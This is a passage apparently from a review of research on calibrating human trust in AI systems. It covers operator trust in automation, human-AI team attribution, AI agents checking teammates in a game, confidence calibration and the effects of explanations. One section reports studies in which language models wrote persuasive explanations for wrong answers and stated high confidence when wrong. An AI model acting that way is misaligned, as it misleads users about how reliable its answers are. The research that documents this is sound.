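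Chen also varied how close together a partner's two failures came. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner, compared with 24% when the failures came in games one and five. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The weighted average would predict more suspicion after the later failure, and the beta model would predict no lasting difference. Chen suggests that agents carry their memory forward as a short story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable". The total number of checks hardly changed, so clustering mainly affected whom the agents checked.

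**Unpredictable faults.** Muir and Moray found in 1996 that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant one. An operator can correct a constant error. If a pump always delivers 20% too little, for example, she can set it 25% higher. She can't correct even an error of a few per cent if she can't predict its direction. Lee and See add that trust falls during a lasting fault only until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. In Victor Riley's 1994 research, people even relied on faulty automation if they had known about the fault beforehand.

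It is hard to name a level of reliability at which people give up on a system. In the studies that Lee and See compare, trust starts to fall steeply at 90%, 70% or 60% reliability. A language model that gets 5% of questions wrong may be harder to trust than its average suggests, because its user often cannot tell which answers are wrong.

In the pasteurisation plant, a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Among the AI agents, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the partner that had failed in the first game. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that partner, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks over the whole team, including teammates that had never made a mistake. Checking everyone may be reasonable, because Chen's agents had to infer an error from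 conflicting answers or the death of a teammate, whereas the plant's operators could observe each controller separately. In a team of copies of one model, an error by one copy may also be evidence that the others are unreliable.

### How a good record reduces checking

Trust also affects how closely people watch a system they continue to use. Muir and Moray found that operators tended to monitor highly trusted automation less. Similarly, in an experiment by Lee, operators looked more often at controllers they did not trust. People may therefore miss occasional faults in a trusted system, so their trust keeps growing when it should fall. They may stop learning how well a system performs because they trust it too much to check it, or because they distrust it and no longer use it.

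In Chen's game, the four more capable models made about 60% to 85% fewer checks when their partner was always right. Once the partner had been right for several games, these models cited its record as a reason to stop checking.

Lee and See cite an argument by Moray that monitoring a partner less may be optimal when it balances the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash never cut back, checking more than five times per game even with a perfect partner. It rarely submitted an answer and survived only 43.8% of the time in the games with failures. Almost all its deaths came from nobody submitting an answer. How much hesitation reduced survival depends on the rules of this game, which made failing to answer deadly.

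The engineer from the earlier examples faces the same choice. Checking an answer takes her 0.2 hours and finds every error, and she loses nine hours to each unchecked error in a client report. Checking is worth the time only if the AI is wrong on more than 2.2% of questions (0.2 / 9). If she knows the AI is right 98% of the time, she should stop checking.

Suppose an update then makes the AI right only 90% of the time. She should start checking again, and until she does she loses an average of 0.7 hours per question. If she has stopped checking altogether, she will not find out until a client complains. If she still checks one answer in ten, which takes an average of just over a minute per question, she will find the first error after 100 questions on average, compared with ten if she checks every answer. Her old record was accurate and her decision to stop checking was sensible, but together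 they make her slow to notice the change.

Temporarily taking over an automated task may keep people alert. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. Some had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes. Afterwards, they were much better at detecting the automation's failures than participants whose automation had stayed on throughout.

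### When use does not reveal errors

The operators of the pasteurisation plant could see the results of each trial. Someone who follows a language model's advice may never learn whether it was right, in which case relying on it gives them no basis for adjusting their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback.

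In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, so that over each participant's first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. After each conversation, participants answered the question again and learned the correct answer.

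The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with their own.

| Model's record | First question | Fourth question | Fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The groups already differed on the first question, before the model had any record, so experience explains only part of the gap between them. Within each group, reliance moved in the direction the loop predicts. Participants had been unsure about the fifth question, which probably explains why they gave in more easily than on the fourth. Even so, 61% accepted the model's answer after it had been wrong on all four earlier questions.

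Participants in this group had noticed the model's errors, rating how often it was wrong at an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A persuasive argument in the next conversation could still sway them. They also could not tell why the model was wrong. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely, so they had no clear basis for deciding whether to doubt the model's competence or its purpose.

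Without feedback, the effect of experience disappeared. Participants accepted answers from a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and from a consistently right one 38% of the time. Any contradictions or weak arguments they noticed did not help them learn which model to trust.

Jones and colleagues conclude from their four experiments that reliance mostly started high and fell when people saw errors, rather than growing as the model performed well. The group in the table whose model was always right is an exception, but its reliance had little room to rise. This fits Muir and Moray's finding that operators began with faith in a machine's purpose. It also makes feedback on errors more urgent, because a user who starts with high trust and sees no errors has no reason to lower it.

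Participants in the last experiment accepted advice from language models more often than from other people (83% compared with 65%), and a good record helped the models more than the human advisers. People were therefore able to learn from a model's record when they found out quickly and with certainty whether its advice was right. Much of the advice people seek from AI doesn't come with such feedback. Someone who changes jobs on an AI's recommendation may wait a year to see the result, and if the move goes badly, the cause may be the advice, the employer or her own performance.

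## What team results reveal about each member

People can learn from a partner's record only if they know which results the partner produced. In Jones and colleagues' experiments this was easy, because participants heard one adviser at a time and then learned the correct answer. In a team, people often see only a final result that several members produced together.

Suppose an AI drafts 100 answers and gets 80 right. A reviewer corrects 15 of the 20 errors and leaves the right answers unchanged, so the team is right 95% of the time. Her manager sees only the 95%, mistakes it for the AI's own accuracy and gives her less time for checking. If she then corrects only five of every 20 errors, the team's accuracy falls to 85%.

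The AI has not changed, but anyone who judges it by the team's results will now think it has got worse. The reviewer could wrongly think it has improved if she judges it by the errors she finds, because she now finds five in every 100 answers instead of 15.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | AI's true reliability | Reliability judged by team results | Reliability judged by errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
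| 75% | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| 25% | 80% | 85% | 95% |

Both estimates are too high, but together they give the right answer. If the AI is right with probability p and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, the team is right with probability

p + (1 − p) × c.

The second term is the share of answers she corrects. Subtracting it from the team's result gives the AI's reliability: 95 − 15 = 80 in the first case and 85 − 5 = 80 in the second. A team that logs corrections can therefore work out how reliable the AI is, as long as the log also includes any right answers she changes to wrong ones. The team's result alone is not enough, since 95% would also fit an AI that is right half the time with a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors. An AI that allocates tasks among people would have the same difficulty judging them from team results alone.

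*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who overestimate an AI put in less effort and oversight of their own. It also argues that people often underestimate AI most where working with it would help them most.

Teams can do much better or much worse than their members. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems were right 81.7% of the time. The people alone were right on just over a third of the questions, and an AI picked at random on just over half. Anyone who assumed that a typical member was as reliable as the team would have overtrusted both the people and the AI systems. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), by contrast, the AI was right on 12 of 15 cases (80%), but people using it were right only 67% of the time. Their accuracy rose on cases where the AI was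 right and fell where it was wrong. Anyone who judged the AI by the team's result would have underestimated the AI's accuracy.

People judge members differently when they can see who did what. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician successfully scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. In some versions he made two errors and corrected them with the help of a reference book or an AI. The researchers combined the results with those of 157 people from an earlier study of academic advising. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, even though the outcome was just as good. Among the 219 people who saw an AI at work, the expert's errors had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the team.

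That is roughly what accurate attribution would look like, although Kim and colleagues did not test whether the effect was larger on trust in the human than on trust in the AI. One result suggests that people can still credit the wrong member. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 on average when an AI monitored him automatically and 4.61 when he worked without one, although he performed equally well in both versions. There was no such difference in the advising study.

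People can also assign blame wrongly. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants, who judged morally serious mistakes for which responsibility was unclear. They held a person more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, apparently because they thought the AI had less autonomy. Holding someone responsible is different from judging them unreliable, but a manager with this tendency might blame the reviewer for the fall to 85%, which the manager's own decision caused.

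### When one member's failure affects trust in others

In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, operators who saw one controller fail kept trusting the others, a pattern researchers call component-specific trust. Keller and Rice found the opposite, system-wide trust, in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Their participants flew a simulated drone while automated aids helped them check two gauges for faults. If one aid was unreliable, they trusted the reliable one less too.

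Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, point out that this sample was small and that the one unreliable aid made up half the system. But the same effect appeared in later experiments with four and eight gauges, where only one aid was unreliable. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than misses did.

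Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. In the first, 94 people imagined a flight, and those told that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the aircraft's other automation. The second, of 120 people, found a similar effect for a rental car with a faulty fuel warning. People with stronger negative feelings about failing automation lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. But the participants knew nothing about how well those devices worked, and a passenger who sees the masks drop for no reason may sensibly wonder whether the aircraft is well maintained.

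Whether distrust of one member should spread to others depends on what they have in common. Suppose the engineer thinks an AI agent is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). She therefore expects it to be right 77.5% of the time. If it gets its first question wrong, she should lower this to 64%. She should also expect 64% from a second agent that is a copy of the first, but still 77.5% from one whose quality is unrelated to the first agent's.

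Distrust of one component can spread to others even when people can see each one's own record and so have less reason to let it spread. In a 2016 study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, feedback on every component helped people tell them apart, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the rest. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes this study and suggests why the plant's operators in Lee and Moray's experiments did better. Those experiments ran over several days, while most later ones lasted less than an hour. Many later experiments also put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which may have left them little capacity to judge each component separately.

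Lopez and colleagues tried to keep trust specific to each component by giving each one its own voice. Eighty-two students used a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms, with either one voice assistant for the whole house or a different one for each room. Every component worked perfectly for 12 trials. Then the living-room component's reliability fell to 60% for 48 trials. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

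| Assistants | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell only in the living room. With one voice, trust in the other rooms changed too, which Lopez and colleagues take as a sign of system-wide trust. But trust in those rooms rose, and they were perfectly reliable. The one-voice group ended with a 44-point trust gap between the reliable rooms and the unreliable one, compared with 18 points in the four-voice group. The one-voice group's trust therefore had better resolution and was probably better calibrated, although it was less "component-specific". The number of voices had no significant effect on how often people used the assistants.

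Distrust can also spread between unrelated AI systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use algorithms that did different tasks. It also describes a study in which seeing one AI behave harmfully increased people's distrust of AI systems in general more than seeing one person do the same increased their distrust of people. Similarly, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected a single AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they were not, which is a failure of functional specificity.

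AI agents may also have to infer who failed, as they did in Chen's escape game. Suppose an agent in that game knows its own part of the four-part password is right and thinks each teammate is right 95% of the time. If the password fails, the chance that any given teammate was wrong rises from 5% to 35%, which is a reason to check the whole team, as Opus and Sonnet did. Only the agent that runs a check sees the result, so teammates can end up with different evidence about the same partner.

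Agents may aim a larger share of their checks at a partner that fails after a good start than at one that fails at the beginning. Chen had the scripted partner answer correctly for three games and then fail twice. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at that partner, compared with 82% when the two failures came first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 43% and 21%. Opus showed the reverse pattern, with 39% and 55%, possibly because the good start still counted in the partner's favor. With so few runs, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

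Changing who works together can help identify a weak member without checking each member's work. Suppose a team of three succeeds at a task only if every member gets their part right, and each member is right 95% of the time. The team then succeeds 86% of the time. If replacing one member with a newcomer lowers this to 63%, the newcomer is right only about 70% of the time. This works only if the tasks stay equally hard and the other members do not change how they work.

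### Who depends on whom

How members divide the work also affects what they can learn about each other. In a 2021 chapter, Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw argued that interdependence, meaning who needs whom for which step, helps people assess a machine's trustworthiness. This requires that people can observe, predict and direct the machine. The National Academies committee stresses directability, which also includes the machine's ability to influence the person. An engineer who can direct an AI can test it, for instance by telling it to repeat a calculation with a different pressure and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

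Verhagen, whose experiment tested this argument, distinguishes four arrangements. The last column of the table gives what a person could learn in each.

| Arrangement | Who needs whom | What a person could learn about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | Each can do every step alone | How its results compare with her own, but little about how it works |
| Complementary independence | Each does steps the other cannot do | Whether it finishes its steps, but not whether she would have done them better |
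| Optional interdependence | Each can work alone, but joint work is faster | How it works, and how much its help adds |
| Required interdependence | Neither can do the steps alone | How it behaves at each step, but not what it could do without her |

Working together lets people see more of their partner's behaviour, but it can make it harder to tell the partner's contribution to the result from their own.

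In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024) assigned 80 people to these arrangements, 20 to each. Every participant had ten minutes to find and rescue victims in a simulated disaster area with a virtual agent called RescueBot. Three times, RescueBot warned of rain and advised the participant either to take shelter or to carry on. Its advice was right the first and third times but wrong the second, and anyone who followed the wrong advice lost ten points and could not move until the rain stopped. RescueBot then explained its mistake and apologised. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each rainfall.

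| Arrangement | Trust after first advice (right) | After second (wrong) | After third (right) | Correlation of trust with advice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

In the two groups that worked jointly, trust fell further and stayed significantly below its starting level. It also more closely followed the share of RescueBot's advice that had been right so far (100%, then 50%, then 67%). Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint work makes trust calibration more accurate.

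The experiment gives this conclusion only limited support. RescueBot's error concerned the weather, whereas the arrangements concerned clearing obstacles and carrying victims, which it did equally well throughout. Everyone could see the mistake, so the joint groups did not learn about it by working more closely with RescueBot. They only reacted to it more strongly, and a large drop in general trust may have been too harsh on a partner that was still good at its other work. A correlation also shows only that trust moved in the right direction, and the researchers report no test of whether the four correlations differ.

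The joint groups may also have had worse luck. The reported averages imply that 12 people in the completely independent group followed the wrong advice, compared with 15 in each of the next two groups and 18 in the group that had to work jointly. People who followed it had more reason to lose trust. Verhagen and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in reliance or injuries, but groups of 20 are too small to rule out this explanation.

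### Trust in individuals, pairs and whole teams

For teams with more than two members, *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trust in individual members, in pairs and in the team as a whole. Its example is a team of two people and two AI agents, which contains six pairs. Every member, human or AI, forms beliefs about the other members, the pairs (including those it does not belong to) and the team.

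In Ulfert and colleagues' theory, trust at each level combines a belief about trustworthiness with a belief about the trust relationship. A nurse might think that a doctor and an AI are both competent but expect them to work badly as a pair because the doctor ignores the AI's advice. Trust in individuals and pairs influences trust in the team. Ulfert and colleagues have not tested the theory, and it covers only the trust that members form at the start. Their search of earlier research found 186 articles, only four of which dealt with mutual or team trust in human-AI teams.

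Judging how far to trust a team requires knowing how its members work together, as well as how reliable each one is. Suppose the team from the first example adds a second reviewer, who also catches 75% of the errors she sees. The team will be right 98.75% of the time if the two reviewers miss errors independently, but will stay at 95% if they miss the same ones. Each member's reliability is the same in both cases, so someone could not tell which result to expect without knowing how often the reviewers miss the same errors. A pair's reliability also depends on the trust within it, since a reviewer who trusts the AI too much will catch fewer of its errors.

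Organisational psychologists define team trust as a belief that members share and that develops as they work together. According to *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), research on human-AI teams often focuses on individuals' beliefs instead. Averaging these beliefs can hide disagreement. An average trust of 0.6 in an AI might mean that everyone trusts it moderately, or that half the team accepts nearly everything it produces and the other half ignores it. *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush) therefore proposes studying how widely trust varies within a team, but offers no data.

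In the study by Kim and colleagues, the expert's errors did not significantly lower trust in the team, which is some evidence that people judge a team separately from its members. However, the raters were imagining themselves as patients or students, so the study provides little evidence about trust among teammates.

### Does better calibration improve team performance?

There is little direct evidence that teams do better when their members trust each other the right amount, even though this seems obvious. The National Academies committee quotes a 2021 paper by Chiou and Lee, which cites three studies as showing that calibrated trust alone does not guarantee better performance.

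A team's results depend partly on whether its members fail on the same tasks. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time. If they get the same questions wrong, the team will be right 80% of the time whichever of them it follows. If their errors are unrelated, a team that always followed whichever member was right would reach 96%. Calibrated trust can add up to 16 percentage points in the second case and nothing in the first. Chiou and Lee also note that relying on an AI that does a task worse than a person can make sense if it frees the person for something more important. A researcher who measured only the AI's task would then see a loss, even though the team as a whole had gained.

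The available numbers come from different kinds of study. In Kong and colleagues' data on 315 people, the gain of 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o came from a statistical rule, not from improved trust. In Verhagen and colleagues' experiment, the groups whose trust followed RescueBot's accuracy most closely suffered no fewer injuries. Among Chen's AI agents, the model that formed trust fastest earned the most in every scenario with failures, and the one that never formed trust earned the least. That comparison covers only six models in a game that penalized hesitation, and the ranking of the other four varied between scenarios.

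Calibrating trust also takes time and mental effort, and Tielman and colleagues list as an open question when it is worth doing. The reviewer in the first example could log every correction so that her manager learns how good the AI really is, but if the logging takes too long, she will have less time to catch the AI's errors.

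## What an AI should tell people about its own reliability

A manager can learn from a log of corrections how reliable an AI is on average, but a reviewer also needs to know which of its answers to check. The AI can help her if it can estimate how likely each answer is to be right and report the estimate in a form she can use. For trust in a team to be well calibrated, the AI also needs to be able to judge how much its partner trusts it and how much it can rely on its partner.

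How an AI reports its reliability matters as much as the estimate itself. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver signaled that it had switched to dead reckoning, but not in a way that alerted the ship's officers.

Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, explain why a user cannot tell from an AI's average accuracy whether it is right in a particular case. If the AI was right on 99% of its test cases, she still does not know whether her case is the one in 100 that it gets wrong. And if her case is unlike any in the test, the 99% does not apply to it.

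### Where a confidence figure comes from

Some AI systems only sort cases into categories, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) points out that these systems can give their confidence in each case as a percentage, while language models can put theirs into words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) distinguish three ways of obtaining a confidence figure from a language model.

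One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to use the probabilities it assigned to its words. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each. Suppose a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of these numbers and convert the result back, which gives 0.71, or an uncertainty of 29%. This measures how predictable the wording was, so a model that gives similar probabilities to "car" and "automobile" will seem uncertain even if the fact is right.

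A simpler method is to ask the model to include its confidence as a percentage with its answer. This works without access to the model's internal numbers, but the percentages tend to be too high. Having the model reason step by step can make them more accurate.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and check how many of the answers agree in meaning. If eight answers out of ten give the same pressure for a pump, the confidence is 80%. Repeating a question takes more computation, and it cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

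### Checking the figure

A confidence figure is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to larger groups. The result is the expected calibration error:

sum over all groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

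Suppose an AI answers 100 of the engineer's questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. For a client report, where a right answer saves an hour and a wrong one wastes nine, the engineer should use only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. If she believes the AI's figures, she will use the 60 answers marked 95% and lose 30 hours overall. If the developer corrects the figures, so that the AI shows 85% instead of 95%, she will use none of those answers and lose no time.

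Besides calibration error, testers need a measure of how well the AI's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, such as the AUC. This AI is right on 77 questions out of 100. If it stated a confidence of 77% every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the engineer could not tell which of its answers were more likely to be right.

Language models' confidence is informative but often too high when they are wrong. In the tests by Steyvers and colleagues, models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, but far from perfectly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on law school admission questions. They chose questions so that the model would get four out of ten wrong, and it may do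 better on ordinary ones. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so neither result shows how well calibrated the best systems of late 2026 are.

People can partly correct for a badly calibrated AI. *Learning to Trust* (2026) compared how often an AI was right at each confidence level with how often participants believed it. Over repeated trials, participants' beliefs came closer to the AI's real accuracy, even when its confidence was systematically distorted or inverted. This learning takes practice and is hard for someone who rarely finds out whether an answer was right.

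The probabilities an AI shows to help people make a decision may not be the best ones for teaching them to make it themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to judge whether white blood cells were cancerous by practising with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. Some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were often too cautious. Others saw either recalibrated probabilities, which were often close to certain, or only a category. Practising with the original, miscalibrated probabilities improved people's own calibration. One possible reason is that near-certainty suits such an accurate AI, but beginners who learn to be that confident will be overconfident because they are right less often.

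### Overall accuracy, confidence or past record

An AI can disclose more than a probability. Cancro and colleagues sort disclosures by content, including similar past cases, the inputs that most influenced a result, and a warning that the current case is unlike the AI's training data. They add that high confidence is useless if the AI is probably working outside that data. The table applies five common kinds of disclosure to an AI that is right on 87% of the engineer's questions but only 55% of the rare ones.

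| Disclosure | Example for a rare question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "Right on 87% of questions" | Whether this question is harder than most |
| Confidence on the case | "55% likely to be right" | Whether the figure is calibrated |
| Record on similar cases | "Right on 11 of 20 similar questions" | Whether those questions are similar in the way that matters |
| Explanation | "The manual gives 6 bar for this pump" | Whether the reason is true and sufficient |
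| Uncertain parts | "The pressure is doubtful, the pump model is not" | Whether the marks fall on the actual errors |

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three. It asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more or less than $80,000. Participants first had ten practice cases, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right. One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and each of these groups got different information about its reliability.

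The researchers produced the record on similar cases by training a second model on the first model's right and wrong predictions. The second model sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the first model had been right about the relevant group. The second model was only 66% accurate at predicting where the first would be wrong.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
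| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence on the case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They also did slightly better than the AI.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to make recommendations for medical AI. It stresses that showing people the AI's record on similar cases improved their decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The full results support a weaker conclusion. People shown the AI's confidence on the case did at least as well as those shown its record. The group that saw the record beat the group that saw only overall accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance with about 50 people in each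 group. The participants were members of the public judging incomes, and doctors may respond differently.

The experiment is more informative about cases where the AI is wrong. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that half came with an appropriately low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. People who saw either confidence or the record were less likely than those who saw only predictions to follow wrong advice with a low figure, but more likely to follow it when the figure was high. Gurney and colleagues describe the record as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the 2025 results, however, the record made people more likely to follow such advice, and its small advantage over confidence was not significant.

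### Do explanations calibrate trust?

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, an AI's explanations made students more confident but no more accurate, although a common argument for explanations is that they let people see whether an AI is right. The 27 students had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and they saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

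In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues gave different information to separate groups of 20 students. One experiment used ten visual puzzles and the other used ten verbal reasoning questions from the law school admission test. The AI got six of the ten right in each experiment. The table shows how often students agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they gave the correct answer when it was wrong.

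| Task | Information shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Law school questions | None | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Law school questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Law school questions | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
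| Law school questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The results on the visual puzzles are only a hint that probabilities work better than explanations. Students who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as those who saw explanations, but the differences in error correction across the four groups with an AI just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. And a student who noticed an error still had to solve the puzzle, which students working alone managed only 24.6% of the time.

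The probabilities contained information that students failed to use. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was clearly ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have corrected slightly fewer errors than the students did, but accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers. Because the calculation reused the same students' answers, the rule still needs to be tested on new ones.

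On the law school questions, students did best when they saw the language model's explanations. They got 72.5% right, compared with 47.0% for those who saw probabilities and 60% for the AI alone. Even so, they failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help when they let the reader verify the answer, and the contrast fits that argument. A student can compare each step of a verbal argument with the text of the question, but for a visual puzzle she first has to translate the words back into shapes. This is only one possible reason for the contrast. The two experiments also used different models, and ChatGPT-5's overconfidence made the probabilities less useful on the law school questions.

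Explanations can be unhelpful even when people can check the subject matter. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which reports Bansal and colleagues' experiments that included law school questions, found that explanations were no better than showing the AI's confidence. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that work, and these helped much less than the ones ChatGPT-5 wrote.

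An explanation can do more harm than good when readers lack the knowledge to check it. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

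The trade publication DHInsights reports a similar imbalance in a study of lay people who judged skin conditions. Explanations by a language model improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points measured from the same baseline, explanations raise average accuracy only if the AI is right in more than about 61% of cases. Above that rate, explanations can make people more accurate on average but worse at catching the AI's errors. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review that found explanations can also raise clinicians' trust even when the recommendation is wrong.

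Language models can argue well for a wrong answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), models prompted to explain incorrect answers often reframed the question or selected details that favoured the wrong answer. These explanations convinced both people and other AI models, although the human raters often disagreed with one another. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated a model's accuracy more when its explanations were longer.

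People may also judge an AI's reliability by the wrong signs. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied quiz teams and found that the features of an explanation that predicted a right answer differed from those people trusted. An AI's agreement with a team's answer was especially persuasive. Teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct AI advice overall, but 64.5% when another AI had confirmed their wrong answer.

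Giving people information to check an AI's answers against may matter more than the form it takes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged whether 15 AI answers were correct, using one of three kinds of supporting information. Their judgments were right 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% of the time with the three kinds, and the differences could be due to chance.

### Showing which parts are uncertain

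A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among many sound ones, and a single percentage for the whole answer doesn't show which claim is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from the language model GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. All participants saw the same answers and could check them by searching the web or following links.

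One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The fourth saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not change agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The diagram also led people to do less checking of their own, perhaps because studying it felt like checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

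The experiment does not show that accurate, detailed warnings would fail. Each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty, and the researchers deliberately kept the flaws of current methods, including overconfidence in wrong answers. If the shading misses an error, a reader who trusts the shading will look in the wrong place.

How an AI words its uncertainty can also change how people respond. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...".

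### When an available answer replaces "I don't know"

Telling people how reliable an AI is helps only if they are willing to leave a question open or work it out themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that following it could not count as sensible use of a reliable tool.

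The table shows the share of questions that participants declined. In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
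| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

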